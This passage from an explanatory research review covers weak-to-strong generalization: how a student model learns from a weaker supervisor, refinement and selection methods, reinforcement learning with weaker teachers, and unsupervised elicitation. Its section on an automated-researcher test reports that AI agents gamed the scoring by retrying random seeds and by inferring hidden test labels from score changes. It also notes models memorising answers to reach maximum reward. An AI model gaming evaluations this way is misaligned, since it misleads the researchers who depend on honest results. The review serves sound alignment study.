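If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student's disagreement with the supervisor is 4, the student's error is 3, because 5² − 4² = 3². The student does not learn the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot represent. If it can represent all of the error, the disagreement is zero and the student is no better than its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies the same relation using KL divergence instead of distance.

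More data can therefore make the student worse. Extra labels bring a learner closer to the truth when the errors are random, but Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on unlimited data from a weak model would make the student imitate it perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified model in which both the student's earlier data and the weak labels are biased. In that model, training on the weak labels does not converge on the truth however many there are, and mixing in the earlier data generally does not help.

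Other models give a more favourable result under specific conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes cases in which the student's error shrinks with the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. It also finds cases with no improvement.

### A retest with open models

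*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a test at Anthropic in which an open model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised another with 4 billion. The models judged chatbot replies, mathematical answers and computer programs. Most existing methods recovered only about 20% of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods on the chatbot replies and reached 23%.

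They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. After 800 hours of combined working time, the agents found a method that recovered 97%. This figure may overstate how well the method works, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others worked out correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. Repeated scoring on one test still favours methods that happen to suit it.

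Results on the other two tasks are better evidence, because the researchers applied the finished methods to them and adjusted only the methods' settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming performance worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which could be chance. Like Advise, the method uses Bayes' rule to combine each label with the student's own prediction, so it overrules a label only if the student gives a high enough probability that the label is wrong. On the production data, the model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting these preferences, asking only for a choice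 between A and B, was too simple.

Two more methods try to use the supervisor only where it helps. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues against using weak labels on questions the student can already answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label is right, and keeps only the labels predicted to be right. The improved student can then supervise the next one. The network needs correct labels from related data, so this method also starts with more information than the weak labels contain.

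### Reinforcement learning with a weaker teacher

In most of these experiments, the student learns to predict labels. For models that write long answers, a common approach is to train the student to match the words the weaker model would choose. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) argues that this ties the student to its teacher, as behavioural cloning does, because the best possible result is the weaker model itself or something derived from it. The paper's method instead compares the weaker model before and after that model's own training, and uses the difference to adjust the size of the student's reinforcement learning updates. This gives the student information about which changes are useful without making the weaker model its target.

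Several good results also use information that doesn't come from the weak teacher. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a weaker model rewrote a stronger model's answers during reinforcement learning. The stronger model's average success rate rose by 12.3% to 65.55%, but the critiques that guided the rewriting used the correct answers. A comparison model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reached 63.75%, so most of the gain did not require the weaker teacher.

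*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained language models to act in interactive tasks, using both the successful and the failed attempts of a weaker model. These students consistently did better than the weaker model. When a search program combined the best parts of different attempts, the student also outperformed a strong model trained with ordinary supervised training. The tasks awarded points for reaching intermediate goals. If the search used those points to choose the best parts, it relied on a task reward that a weak supervisor alone could not supply.

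What the student already knows also matters when the reward is poor. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with few problems, noisy rewards, or rewards that the models generated without outside labels. In successful runs, the reward and the results on new problems rose together for a long time, while in unsuccessful runs the reward quickly reached its maximum because the model had memorised answers. A small Llama model failed in all three settings, but succeeded in all of them after further pretraining on relevant text and training on examples of written-out reasoning. This fits the explanation that weak feedback draws out existing abilities, and may partly explain why Llama models did worse than Qwen models with faulty rewards.

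### People as the weak supervisors

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, removes the supervisor and relies only on the model's existing knowledge. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has the model label the data, searches for labels that are consistent with one another, and trains the model on them. This worked as well as training on correct labels, and better than training on labels from paid online workers, on three tasks: checking mathematical solutions, judging whether answers were truthful, and comparing chatbot replies.

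The study also included a task on which language models are much better than people. Five annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model reached 80% without their labels and did worse with them. This is the best evidence with real people that a model can have an ability its supervisors lack, and that their labels can worsen its performance. It doesn't show that weak supervision works, because the model succeeded without the annotators' labels. The method also fails when the model has no prominent internal representation of what the researchers want, such as a personal preference that nobody has told it about.

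*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) gives the strongest reason for caution. It tested methods that use no labels, and methods that use labels only for easy examples, on data designed to resemble difficult real cases. All the methods it studied did worse when something other than truth stood out in the data. For example, if most of the true statements were polite, a method might sort statements by politeness. Some methods also did worse when one kind of answer was much more common than the other, and many were overconfident on questions of value that have no agreed answer. Combining several predictors helped only partly. In real use, developers would have no correct labels with which to detect these failures.

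### Would people's mistakes be easier to copy?

The main objection to the original experiment, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a small language model is a poor stand-in for a person. Their large models had little practice at predicting small models' outputs, whereas future models will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. A student trained on people's labels could then more easily learn to give the answer a person would give than the true one.

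Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of easily copied errors by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, so that the student only had to repeat it. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Recovery with the confidence loss varied widely between tasks, and the loss still helped on several. If human errors are this easy to copy, we can learn little about human supervision from the original results. Nobody knows where human errors fall between this extreme and a small model's errors. To find out, Burns and colleagues suggest having young schoolchildren label data for a strong model.

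"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" has a better reply to a related objection, that the large models had probably already seen human answers to similar questions. It used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a classifier built on DINO, a vision network that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%. Trained on correct labels, the student would have reached 74.9%, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and that ceiling. A student can therefore surpass its supervisor without having seen any answers in pretraining. The test does not show whether a student that had learned to predict its supervisor's mistakes would copy them, because DINO, like the large models, had no practice at this.

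People supervising a more capable system may also be reliable only on easy cases. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, but the models did no better on hard puzzles than models without this training, and sometimes did slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on hard ones, so the result depends on the task even when every label is right.
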